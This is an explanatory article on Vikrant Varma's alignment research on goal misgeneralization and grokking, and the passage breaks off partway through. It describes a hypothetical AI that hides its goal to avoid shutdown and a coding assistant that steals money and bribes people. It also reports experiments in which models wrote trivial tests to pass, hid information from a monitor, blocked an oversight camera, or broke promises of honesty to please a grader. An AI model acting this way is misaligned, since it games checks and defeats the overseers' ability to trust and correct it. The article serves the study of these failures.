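# Vikrant Varma's research on goal misgeneralization, grokking and unsupervised knowledge discovery

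## Who Vikrant Varma is and what his three papers have in common

Vikrant Varma is a research engineer who has worked at Google DeepMind on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the aims their designers intend. He is known mainly for three papers written with colleagues in 2022 and 2023. In one, they collected cases of AI systems that learned the wrong goal from correct feedback. In another, they explained why some neural networks start to generalise long after memorising their training data. In the last, they tested methods for finding out, without labelled answers, what a language model knows, and found that the methods picked up other things instead.

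### Career and authorship

Most of the public information about his career comes from an interview that Daniel Filan published on his podcast, AXRP, in April 2024. Varma said he had mostly worked in software engineering, joined DeepMind around 2019 and was on its alignment team about a year later. (DeepMind described the team's subject in a recruiting notice as situations in which an AI system knowingly acts against its designers' wishes.) He had no research experience at that point and, by his own account, spent the next two or three years mainly learning how people in the field think, what interested his teammates, and which of their projects would gain most from good engineering done fast.

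His publication list on dblp fits that account. It begins in 2020 with *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, a paper with 24 authors. In early 2022 he was second of six authors on *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The three papers he is known for came next. He then changed subject, and by April 2024 he was technical lead of Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into readable parts, although he told Filan that he was very new to the field. He co-authored several papers on sparse autoencoders that year. In 2025 he was second author of *MONA*, a paper on a way to curb reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in its reward.

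Varma was technical lead of the autoencoder work in spring 2024, but it is unclear whether he still is. The latest dated record of where he works is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), which lists him as a core contributor affiliated with Google DeepMind and gives no job title.

None of the three papers is his alone. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, mark Rohin Shah and Varma as equal contributors among seven authors. The same two share equal credit on the grokking paper, this time with Varma's name in front: Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, are five in all. The knowledge discovery paper has three equal contributors. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, note that Sebastian Farquhar, Varma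 and Zachary Kenton contributed equally and that their order is random, so Varma's second place there means nothing. Shah and Kenton are authors of all three papers. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Shah in December 2025, Shah was head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.)

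### How training can leave the choice of solution open

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Chinchilla, one of the language models in the knowledge discovery paper, has 70 billion of them. The parameters start at random values. A program runs the network on examples and computes the training loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, moves every parameter a little in that direction, and repeats the procedure many times. This is called gradient descent. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward for what the system did rather than a correct answer to copy, but the parameters still move in small steps towards a better score.

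Developers want a network to generalise, meaning to perform well on inputs it did not see in training, since they usually already have the answers to the training examples. This is easier when the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, but often they don't. A difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later is called a distribution shift.

Suppose a bakery sometimes sells its bread at half price, and a customer wants to work out when. She has paid half price on several Friday evenings and full price on several Tuesday mornings. Both "half price on Fridays" and "half price in the evening" fit what she has seen, and more visits at those same times won't help her choose between them. She was always charged the correct price, but the two rules predict different prices for a Tuesday evening, and nothing she has seen shows which rule is right.

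A network with only two parameters can be in the same position. Let *a* be the weight it gives to "today is Friday" and *b* the weight it gives to "it is evening". The output is the sum of the weights that apply, and it should be 1 for half price and 0 for full price. On Tuesday mornings neither weight applies, so the output is 0 whatever the weights are, and these visits don't change the weights. On Friday evenings the output is *a* + *b*, and the loss is (*a* + *b* − 1)². Because the loss depends only on the sum, gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them stays what it was at the start.

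If training starts with *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0, it ends with *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.2. The output for a Tuesday evening is then 0.2, which is close to "full price". If the starting values are swapped, that output is 0.8. Both networks have zero loss, and testing them on Friday evenings or Tuesday mornings could not reveal a difference.

This is called underspecification, which means that several learned solutions fit the training data equally well. Whatever makes training settle on one of them, other than the data, is called inductive bias. Here, part of it is the way gradient descent moves both weights together. Engineers often also penalize large weights, and a mild penalty would change the outcome. Both runs would end with *a* and *b* close to one half each, and the output for a Tuesday evening would be undecided.

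Shah and colleagues describe the problem in general terms. Training picks a function from a large family by its score on the training data. A problem can arise whenever two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on that data but behave differently on the test data. Inductive biases and chance, such as the random starting values, determine which one the developer gets. This can happen without a distribution shift, but a shift makes a bad result more likely because the new situations may be the ones where the two solutions behave differently.

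### Three questions about underspecification

With this in hand, the three papers can be read as three questions about one problem.

The goal misgeneralization paper describes a failure in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them competently for an unintended goal. Varma and his co-authors distinguished this from specification gaming, where the reward or the instructions are themselves flawed. In their cases the feedback was correct but "underspecified", so more than one goal was consistent with it. They acknowledged that this framing shows only that training could produce either the intended or the unintended goal, not which one it will produce.

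In the grokking paper, Varma and colleagues offered an explanation, for one narrow setting, of what decides which solution a network learns. They studied small networks that can do well on their training data either by memorising it or by learning the general rule. They argued for an inductive bias precise enough to test: given a penalty on large parameters, training ends up favouring whichever mechanism produces confident answers with smaller parameters.

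If a developer could read what a network has learned from its internal numbers, they would not need to predict it or wait for a new situation to reveal it. The knowledge discovery paper examines a method that tries to do this for the facts a language model holds, by training a small classifier on the model's internals. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a great many different classifiers satisfy the method's training objective. The method is therefore underspecified too, and inductive biases determine what it finds.

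This is an interpretation, and Varma and his coauthors do not present the papers as a series. The goal misgeneralization paper gives it some support, because its possible remedies include a better understanding of inductive biases and better tools for inspecting a network's computation. But they also include more varied training data, systems that defer to people when unsure, and the use of AI models to help evaluate other models, and none of Varma's three papers is mainly about those. The grokking paper also fits awkwardly in one respect. Its test questions come from the same arithmetic task as its training questions, so the network never faces a new kind of situation like the bakery on a Tuesday evening.

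Varma himself gave a more practical explanation when Filan asked what the three projects had in common. He said that an engineer without much research experience could work on all of them, and that this had been one of his main criteria for choosing them. He was picking from projects his colleagues already wanted to do, so any common concern in the papers probably owes at least as much to the team as to him.

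### His outlook in April 2024

Filan also asked whether research into how networks work might do harm by helping people build more powerful systems sooner. Varma said he was very uncertain about this, and that the answer depended on how one expects AI progress to go and on what other researchers would do anyway. He then described one scenario he found plausible.

In it, developers move towards AGI about as fast as they can. There is monitoring, along with red lines and responsible scaling policies, in which companies tie their safety measures to how capable their models become. If there is danger, as he expected, the parties coordinate a slowdown or even a pause as systems reach roughly human level. He hoped people would then use those systems to make a lot of progress on alignment, because by then it would be clear that this was the main safe use for them, or that developers needed it to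 make a positive case for safety instead of pointing to a lack of evidence of danger. He did not know how long this would take, but said the parties could "presumably" stop anyone outside the agreement from racing ahead in the meantime.

That "presumably" is an important qualification. Varma attached conditions to nearly every step and gave no dates or probabilities, so it would be a mistake to quote the sketch as a forecast. The slowdown matters most, because without it there may be no time for the alignment work that is supposed to follow.

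Some of the same ideas appear a year later in the paper by Shah and colleagues. They found it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, and that AI which automates research could then speed up its own development, leaving people very little time to notice and react to problems. They concluded that AI may have to take on more of the safety work, though they were not mainly aiming for a system that does safety research. Varma is one of thirty authors, and the paper does not show how strongly he holds each of these views. Shah is his closest collaborator, but Shah's views can't be taken as Varma's either. By December 2025 Shah was arguing, in Wiblin's summary, that people in AI safety should stop seeking commitments from companies and put their effort into expert oversight, governance and research that companies will actually use. That is hard to reconcile with a plan that relies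 on red lines and scaling policies, at least if those are voluntary.

Varma was torn about whether to publish research on the insides of networks. If events went roughly as he had sketched, he didn't think this research would make AI systems much more powerful than they would become anyway. But he expected the people who build those systems to start using its techniques within a few years, and he said he was "pretty sympathetic" to the argument that people who do this research out of concern for safety should do it in secret. Yet about four months after the interview, he was a co-author of *Gemma Scope*, an open release of sparse autoencoders for one of Google's language models. This suggests that the argument for secrecy had not prevailed, though it doesn't make Varma inconsistent, because he had only expressed sympathy and one engineer hardly sets a laboratory's publication policy.

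By then his taste in projects had also changed, and he told Filan he now felt drawn to high-risk work that might matter if the plan, which he saw as "alignment by default", did not go as expected. He thought this work was potentially more neglected. Some of it may also need years of sequential research, in which case it has to begin before it is clearly needed. His example was the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is information inside a model that its outputs may not reveal. He said researchers could already do useful experiments on it, but somebody also had to think about methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people. He thought that by the time anyone runs into that problem in earnest, they are probably in quite a bad situation.

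## 2022: how a system can learn the wrong goal from correct feedback

The most familiar source of wrong goals in AI systems is a flawed reward, which leads to specification gaming. For instance, people who rate a chatbot's answers tend to give higher scores to answers they already agree with, so a chatbot trained on their ratings learns to flatter. The obvious response is to fix the reward. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind wrote about specification gaming in a 2020 blog post.

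In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a case where correct feedback isn't enough. A trained model may itself search for actions that score well on an objective represented inside it, which they called mesa-optimization. That objective may differ from the one its designers used in training.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues then showed in 2022 that trained agents do learn wrong goals from correct rewards. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the far right. Agents learned to play it well. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents usually ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and, as a check, made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward as before,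 so it had presumably been bumping into the coin by accident on its way to the end.

### The definition

Hubinger's earlier account applied only to models that run a search internally, and Langosco's only to reinforcement learning. Langosco's also counted any agent that acts in a goal-directed way but fails to get a high reward, even if the agent could not have done better. Shah, Varma and their co-authors wanted a definition for any learning system, and they built it from two simpler ideas.

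One idea is capability. A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could teach it from scratch. Tuning might mean a little extra training or only a better prompt. The authors call this definition provisional. The other idea is that a model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* of doing some task if, without any tuning, an observer can view the model as doing that task well. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. On the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" describe the agent equally well.

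Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, a model is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The capability condition excludes models that can't do the task. The definition doesn't require reinforcement learning, an internal search, or an internal representation of a goal.

### Gopher's unnecessary question

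One example is an experiment on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The model was not retrained. Its prompt contained a short instruction and ten sample dialogues. In each, a person asks for the value of an expression such as −3 − *f* + *q*, and the computer asks for *f*, then for *q*, and then gives the answer. All ten expressions have exactly two unknowns. The experiment then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number, and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer.

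When an expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for their values and then answered. It also asked a question when there were no unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user typed 6, even though the instruction described a computer that gives the value once all the variables are known.

The prompt serves as the training data here. "Ask only for what is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer" both fit all ten dialogues, and they lead to different behaviour only when nothing is missing. Gopher could evidently do the sum, and its behaviour with one unknown shows that it could stop asking once it had enough information. One extra example without unknowns would probably have fixed the problem.

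The rule "always ask two questions" also fits all ten dialogues, but Gopher did not learn it. Its inductive bias therefore favoured a fairly sensible reading over the most literal one, though not quite the intended one.

### Agents in simulated worlds

DeepMind researchers had trained an agent in a 3D world to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order was sometimes present and sometimes vanished partway through, so the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. Shah and colleagues then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always heads for a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties, and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, which gave it enough information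 to detect the mistake.

With its view turned upside down instead, the agent got stuck. That is also a failure to generalise, but a fairly harmless one, since an agent that does nothing scores about zero. An agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can do much worse.

Varma and his co-authors designed two other cases themselves. In one, an agent on a grid earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but each one destroys the next monster that attacks. They trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training data could have distinguished the two goals, because the agent had earned points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that valued shields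 also scored well over 25 steps, which was enough for training to produce one. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which include some time without monsters, didn't have this problem and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

In the other example, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and it learns continuously, with no separate test. New trees appear more often when more trees are standing. The chance of a new tree is 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log(11), where *n* is the number of trees, with a floor of one in a million. That gives 30% with ten trees, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both fitted its experience. Then it became good enough to cut down every tree, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. The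 agent's own growing skill caused the distribution shift. With the floor set to zero, the forest never came back.

The paper lists its final case only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had seen few harmful requests in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters during training to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the feedback itself would have been wrong, which would make this specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers, so it remains unclear which failure this was. The two failures are clearly distinct by definition, but telling them apart in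 practice requires knowing what feedback the raters would have given.

### From wrong goals to catastrophe

Shah and colleagues then ask what this could mean for much more capable systems. They imagine two, both knowledgeable and intelligent. One does its task as its designers intended. The other has a different goal, but behaves well in training because it knows that people may shut it down if it doesn't. Since both behave well, feedback on behaviour can't favour one over the other, however accurate it is. A developer who happens to get the second has a system that is looking for ways around human oversight.

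The paper's longest illustration is a coding assistant that learns the goal of getting people to click "merge" on its work. Writing useful code is the best way to get clicks until the assistant becomes able to steal money and bribe people to click. Varma and his coauthors expected this story to be "quite implausible" as written, but they knew of no concrete technical reason to rule out such a catastrophe.

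The claim that identical behaviour earns identical feedback is hard to dispute, but the experiments give less support to the rest of the argument. The sphere-visiting agent behaved well in training because following the bot happened to be right, not because it understood that it was in training. A deceptive system needs that understanding, a goal that extends beyond training and a reason to hide that goal, and the paper assumes all three. The paper also acknowledges that many of its examples were designed to show the failure, so they are little evidence of how likely it is in practice. It calls for others to estimate, for example, what fraction of the features that never change in training would cause the failure if they changed later.

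A related objection is that this definition of a goal is too broad. If a goal is any task that a model's behaviour can be viewed as doing well, almost everything has goals. The paper's appendix includes an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, because every wolf in its training data stood in snow. The paper presents this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, but the classifier could equally be said to have learned a bad rule, and it will never deceive anyone in pursuit of that goal. For its main examples, the paper does require a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible. The invisible coin test is a better safeguard because it checks what the agent responds to instead of relying on a description of what it did. Even so, such a broad definition makes examples of the failure easy to find, so each one is weak evidence about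 the kind of goal that the catastrophe argument needs.

In 2026, Shah did not see catastrophic misalignment as the compelling default. This is consistent with the paper, which calls goal misgeneralization a "plausible mechanism" for catastrophe but gives no probability.

### Whether more varied training helps

The paper offers no complete remedy. A system could defer to people whenever the solutions that fit its data disagree, but it might then defer far too often. A deceptive model might learn to fool interpretability tools, which are used to study a network's internal computation. A better understanding of inductive biases might let researchers predict which goal a system will learn, but the paper does not provide that understanding.

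More varied training data was the remedy with experimental support. It had fixed the problem in the monster gridworld, and in CoinRun, agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But it is hard to know what to vary. The experimenters knew that the coin's position mattered, whereas a developer has to guess which of the many things that stayed the same in training will change later.

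In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tried to automate the guessing. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. Suppose the rewards are scaled so that the most the mouse can lose in any maze is 1. If the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most α on average. Training only gets within some margin ε of the best possible score, so it can produce this corner-running mouse whenever α ≤ ε.

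Their alternative uses regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible score in a given maze. An adversary picks the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the mouse's failures are no longer averaged with many easy successes. The researchers proved that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mix of the available mazes.

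With ordinary training on random mazes, the mouse learned to run to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the mazes. In a variant where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods needed only 1% in the corner maze, and some needed less. In a harder game with keys and chests, however, one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong. If mazes that reveal the wrong goal never occur in training, the adversary can help only if it can construct them. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in those rare mazes, where a designer is least likely to have checked it.

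All of this works on goals that depend on an incidental feature of the training environment, such as where the cheese usually is. A model might instead learn to do whatever the grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards. As long as the grader is right, that goal produces the intended behaviour in every environment, so adding environments doesn't expose it. If the grader is wrong, the same goal leads to specification gaming, so one learned disposition can produce either failure.

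Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to detect reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour followed. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wants, never how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy. To check the method, they ran it on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which party the model was trained to please in every case.

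They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% after learning that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so its behavior changed mainly when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The model also became more sensitive to the grader on some of the other coding and alignment tasks, but there was little change in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

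This is the closest thing yet to evidence for the 2022 thought experiment, since good behaviour in training did depend on what the model predicted would be rewarded. It still isn't a case of a model with a secret plan, and it is unclear how general the effect is. In December 2026, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate when the same test was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does count against assuming that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

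More varied training may even make this problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. The intuition is that working out what the grader wants is reinforced in every environment, while a habit useful in only one is reinforced only there. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it starts out very rare. If these predictions hold for large models, varied training, the remedy that worked for CoinRun, would replace one wrong goal with another that is harder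 to catch.

### Two later papers with Varma

Varma returned to these problems as a co-author of two papers in 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al.) treats goal misgeneralization as a reason not to rely on good feedback alone. Once developers can tell good behaviour from bad, they still have to find the situations in which a model needs that feedback. The paper proposes searching for them with automated adversarial training and continued training after release. It also discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. In one kind, developers would argue that the system must be pursuing the intended goal because training rewarded that goal. Goal misgeneralization is a serious obstacle to this argument, because nobody knows how to show that training covered enough of the situations the system will meet. Partly for this reason, the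 paper calls for monitoring and access controls that limit the damage even if the model is misaligned.

The other paper, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), is about the opposite failure, where the reward itself is flawed. It addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow from it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without waiting to see the outcome. The agent therefore gets no extra reward for a plan that works for reasons the overseer can't foresee.

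In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the training process scored against those same tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, all with the same output, so that almost any code would pass. The model earned a high reward even though its code performed poorly. With MONA it earned a lower reward, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests. MONA prevented reward hacking in two other experiments. In one, ordinary training led a model to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes on a loan application, where a monitor would miss it. In the other, ordinary training led an agent on a grid to block the camera that was supposed to check its work.

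Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't stop a hack that takes a single step, such as flattery, and that an agent trained with it will miss good strategies its overseer doesn't understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time. MONA only removes an incentive, so a model that has picked up a goal of its own elsewhere in training may still carry out a long plan that MONA never rewarded.

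## 2023: why networks generalise long after memorising

In 2021 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on the examples kept back for testing. Normally little changes after that, because a network that makes no mistakes in training has little left to learn. But when training ran for much longer, test accuracy climbed to 100%. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking.

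A typical task is addition modulo 113. The inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, like the hours on a clock. There are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. A network can memorise the answers for the pairs in its training set, or it can learn a method of addition that works for every pair.

By 2023 researchers had proposed several explanations for grokking. Ziming Liu and colleagues first proposed that the network has to find a good internal representation of the numbers, and later that its parameters start out too large and take a long time to shrink to a size at which it generalises. Vimal Thilak and colleagues pointed to "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss late in training. Beren Millidge suggested that the network takes a random walk among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. Neel Nanda and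 colleagues thought that training favours the general solution because it is simpler. Varma and colleagues agreed that simplicity mattered and set out to make the idea precise enough to test.

### Why an alignment researcher would care

Varma told Filan that one reason to care about grokking in 2021 was its resemblance to one way people imagine an AI system turning dangerous, in which a network behaves normally and then suddenly starts generalising very differently. He called the likeness superficial, and Nanda's group gave a good reason to agree. They found that the mechanism for adding grows smoothly inside the network, so only the test score changes suddenly.

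His other reason was that grokking was one of several confusing facts about deep learning, and understanding it might show what kinds of program training tends to find. He called such research the science of deep learning, in which researchers study what a given training process and dataset will produce in general, including the inductive biases of the process. He distinguished this from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers identify the circuits (internal mechanisms) that do a particular job in one trained network. Varma said that this distinction was simplified and that the two fields would help each other. He also credited Shah with many of his own opinions on the subject.

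He thought the work was neglected because it is risky and hard for a company to justify when it could be paying people to lower the loss of a large model, though he said he was guessing about companies' motives. He wanted the ordinary method of the natural sciences, which goes back and forth between theories and experiments that could prove them wrong.

### Two circuits and a penalty

For each question, a network gives every possible answer a score called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, averaged over the training examples. The parameter norm, written ‖θ‖, measures how large the parameters are taken together: square each one, add up the squares and take the square root. Weight decay is a penalty on this norm. The whole loss is

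L = L(cross-entropy) + α × ½‖θ‖²

where the constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

After a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by multiplying all its logits by the same number above 1, which makes it more confident in the right answers. This usually takes larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. Training settles where the two effects balance.

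Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces logits of the same size with a smaller parameter norm. They explain grokking by proposing that a network can fit its training data with either a memorising circuit or a generalising one, and that the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network therefore memorises early in training. Once the generalising circuit develops, training can lower the loss further by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit, and test accuracy rises.

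They checked that these ingredients are enough with a simulation in which each circuit was a lookup table with an adjustable strength. The simulation reproduced the delayed fall in test loss. When they made the generalising table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were learned equally quickly, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

A generalising circuit should be more efficient on large training sets because memorising becomes less efficient as the data grow, while generalising does not. If one addition question is added to the training set, a circuit that can add already gets it right and needn't change, but a circuit that has memorised the other answers will probably get it wrong and need extra norm to correct it. With only a handful of questions, memorising should be more efficient, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally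 efficient.

The theory also covers networks with both circuits. In an invented example, the generalising circuit has norm 1 at full strength, the memorising circuit has norm 2, and both give the same logits on the training questions. Their weights must therefore add up to 1 to keep the total logits fixed. If logits grow in proportion to the parameters, giving the generalising circuit a weight of 0.8 and the memorising circuit 0.2 produces a squared norm of (0.8 × 1)² + (0.2 × 2)² = 0.80, compared with 1.00 for the generalising circuit alone. The network with the lowest norm therefore keeps a little memorisation, even though memorising is less efficient.

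In a network with several layers, doubling every parameter can much more than double the logits. If the logits grow as the fourth power of the parameters, a circuit with weight *w* needs *w*^¼ of its full norm. The penalty for the same split is then √0.8 × 1² + √0.2 × 2² ≈ 2.68, while the penalty for the generalising circuit alone is still 1.00, so it is best to drop the memorising circuit. The threshold for this is logits that grow as the square of the parameters, because the penalty grows as the square of the norm.

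Varma also drew a prediction from this that isn't in the paper. If logits grow slowly enough with the parameters, some memorisation should remain even with plenty of data, leaving a small gap between training and test performance. He told Filan that this gap exists and that its size should be predictable from the measured efficiencies.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues ran their main tests on addition modulo 113 with one-layer transformers, small versions of the networks behind language models. To measure each circuit's efficiency, they needed networks that used only that circuit. They made memorisers by training on random answers, which leave no rule to find. To make generalisers, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the output came from the method Nanda's group had identified, in which the network treats numbers as rotations and combines them.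 As predicted, memorisers needed a larger norm to produce the same logits when the dataset grew, and generalisers did not. But efficiency varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

The theory predicts that grokking should be reversible. The researchers trained a network on all 12,769 questions until it could add, then continued training it on only some of them. If this subset is below the critical size, memorising is more efficient and the network should go back to it. This happened, and they called it ungrokking. Test accuracy dropped sharply from high to nearly zero as the subset shrank. The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay won't move this threshold, which depends only on how the two efficiencies compare, and the curves for different strengths almost coincided. Ungrokking also appeared in other arithmetic and symmetry tasks,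 and in most of them the threshold again stayed in place when weight decay varied.

This is the best evidence in the paper, partly because other theories have trouble explaining it. If grokking were only a matter of finding the right representation of the numbers, that would not explain why a network loses the representation after finding it. Varma made a similar argument against the random walk theory, since the network has already reached the right solution, but that argument seems weaker. With fewer training questions, more memorising solutions fit the data, so a random walk could drift away from the general solution. It is less clear why this would happen at a sharp threshold that weight decay doesn't move.

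Reviewers asked how ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which networks lose old skills when they train on something new. In ungrokking, the experimenters only remove questions from the training set, so the network sees nothing new. It also loses the skill suddenly instead of gradually. Varma first told Filan that the theory predicts the exact dataset size at which this happens, but when Filan questioned this, he agreed that it predicts only that a threshold exists, not where it is.

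Near the critical dataset size, the theory allows a network to end up with either one circuit or a mix of both. A mix would give middling test accuracy, which the authors called semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 questions. At least six clearly semi-grokked, and the one they show in detail ended at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. This is weaker support for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory was compatible with either outcome.

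The two experiments also give different critical sizes. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 questions reached a test accuracy of roughly 70%. Networks that could already add fell to that level only when trained on 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point shouldn't matter this much. In an appendix, though the point belonged in the main text, the authors concluded that the critical size is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting values and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

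### What the theory leaves out

In the theory, each circuit has its own parameters, and the two interact only through the sum of their logits. Varma told Filan that this was "completely unrealistic". In real networks, both circuits get much of their norm from the same weights, probably because each uses whichever weights started out large. He imagined one memorising circuit gradually turning into another, rather than a fixed circuit fading, but said he had no great picture of how this works.

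The simplified version also predicts that test accuracy will jump straight from 0% to 100% when the generalising circuit's logits overtake the memorising circuit's. In practice, accuracy passes through values like 50%, because the generalising circuit is more confident on some questions than on others. These gaps mean that the theory explains little about how a network reaches its final state, though they don't refute its predictions about what that state is.

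It doesn't explain the delay either. In the simulation, the authors made the generalising circuit develop slowly by giving it a much smaller starting value. They took a possible explanation for this slowness from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. A network can memorise answers one at a time, but a general method has several parts that are useful only together. While each part is weak, improving any other part brings little benefit, so all of them grow slowly at first. Varma thought the random starting network must also contain a faint version of the method for training to strengthen.

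In 2026, researchers were still trying to explain the delay between memorising and generalising. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes the length of the delay as a fundamental unresolved question. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) describes the generalising solutions as a compact core inside a shell of memorising ones, and derives the time a network takes to move from the shell to the core. The network's path combines a steady drift with random motion, which partly revives the idea of a random walk.

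### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious objection to the theory is that networks sometimes grok without any weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues called this their biggest limitation. They said the theory was incomplete but not wrong, because gradient descent may have some other bias towards efficient circuits. The speed of grokking would then depend on the combined effect of that bias and weight decay. This was speculation, although it would explain why weaker weight decay slows grokking without always preventing it.

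A month later, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues published *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), which gave a counterexample aimed partly at Varma's paper. Their two-layer network grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while its parameter norm rose. They proposed that a network is "lazy" at first, fitting the data with its initial features, and only later becomes "rich", learning features suited to the task. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant keeps it lazy for longer, and this lengthened the delay before generalisation, while a small constant removed the delay. The same adjustment could eliminate grokking in the one-layer transformer that Nanda's group had studied.

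This rules out a falling norm as a general explanation of grokking, but not the claim that efficiency decides the outcome when there is weight decay. Varma and his co-authors were confident only of that narrower claim. The two accounts may be compatible. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), a network quickly reaches the lazy solution and then moves slowly towards one with a smaller norm. Weight decay can trigger this second phase or speed it up.

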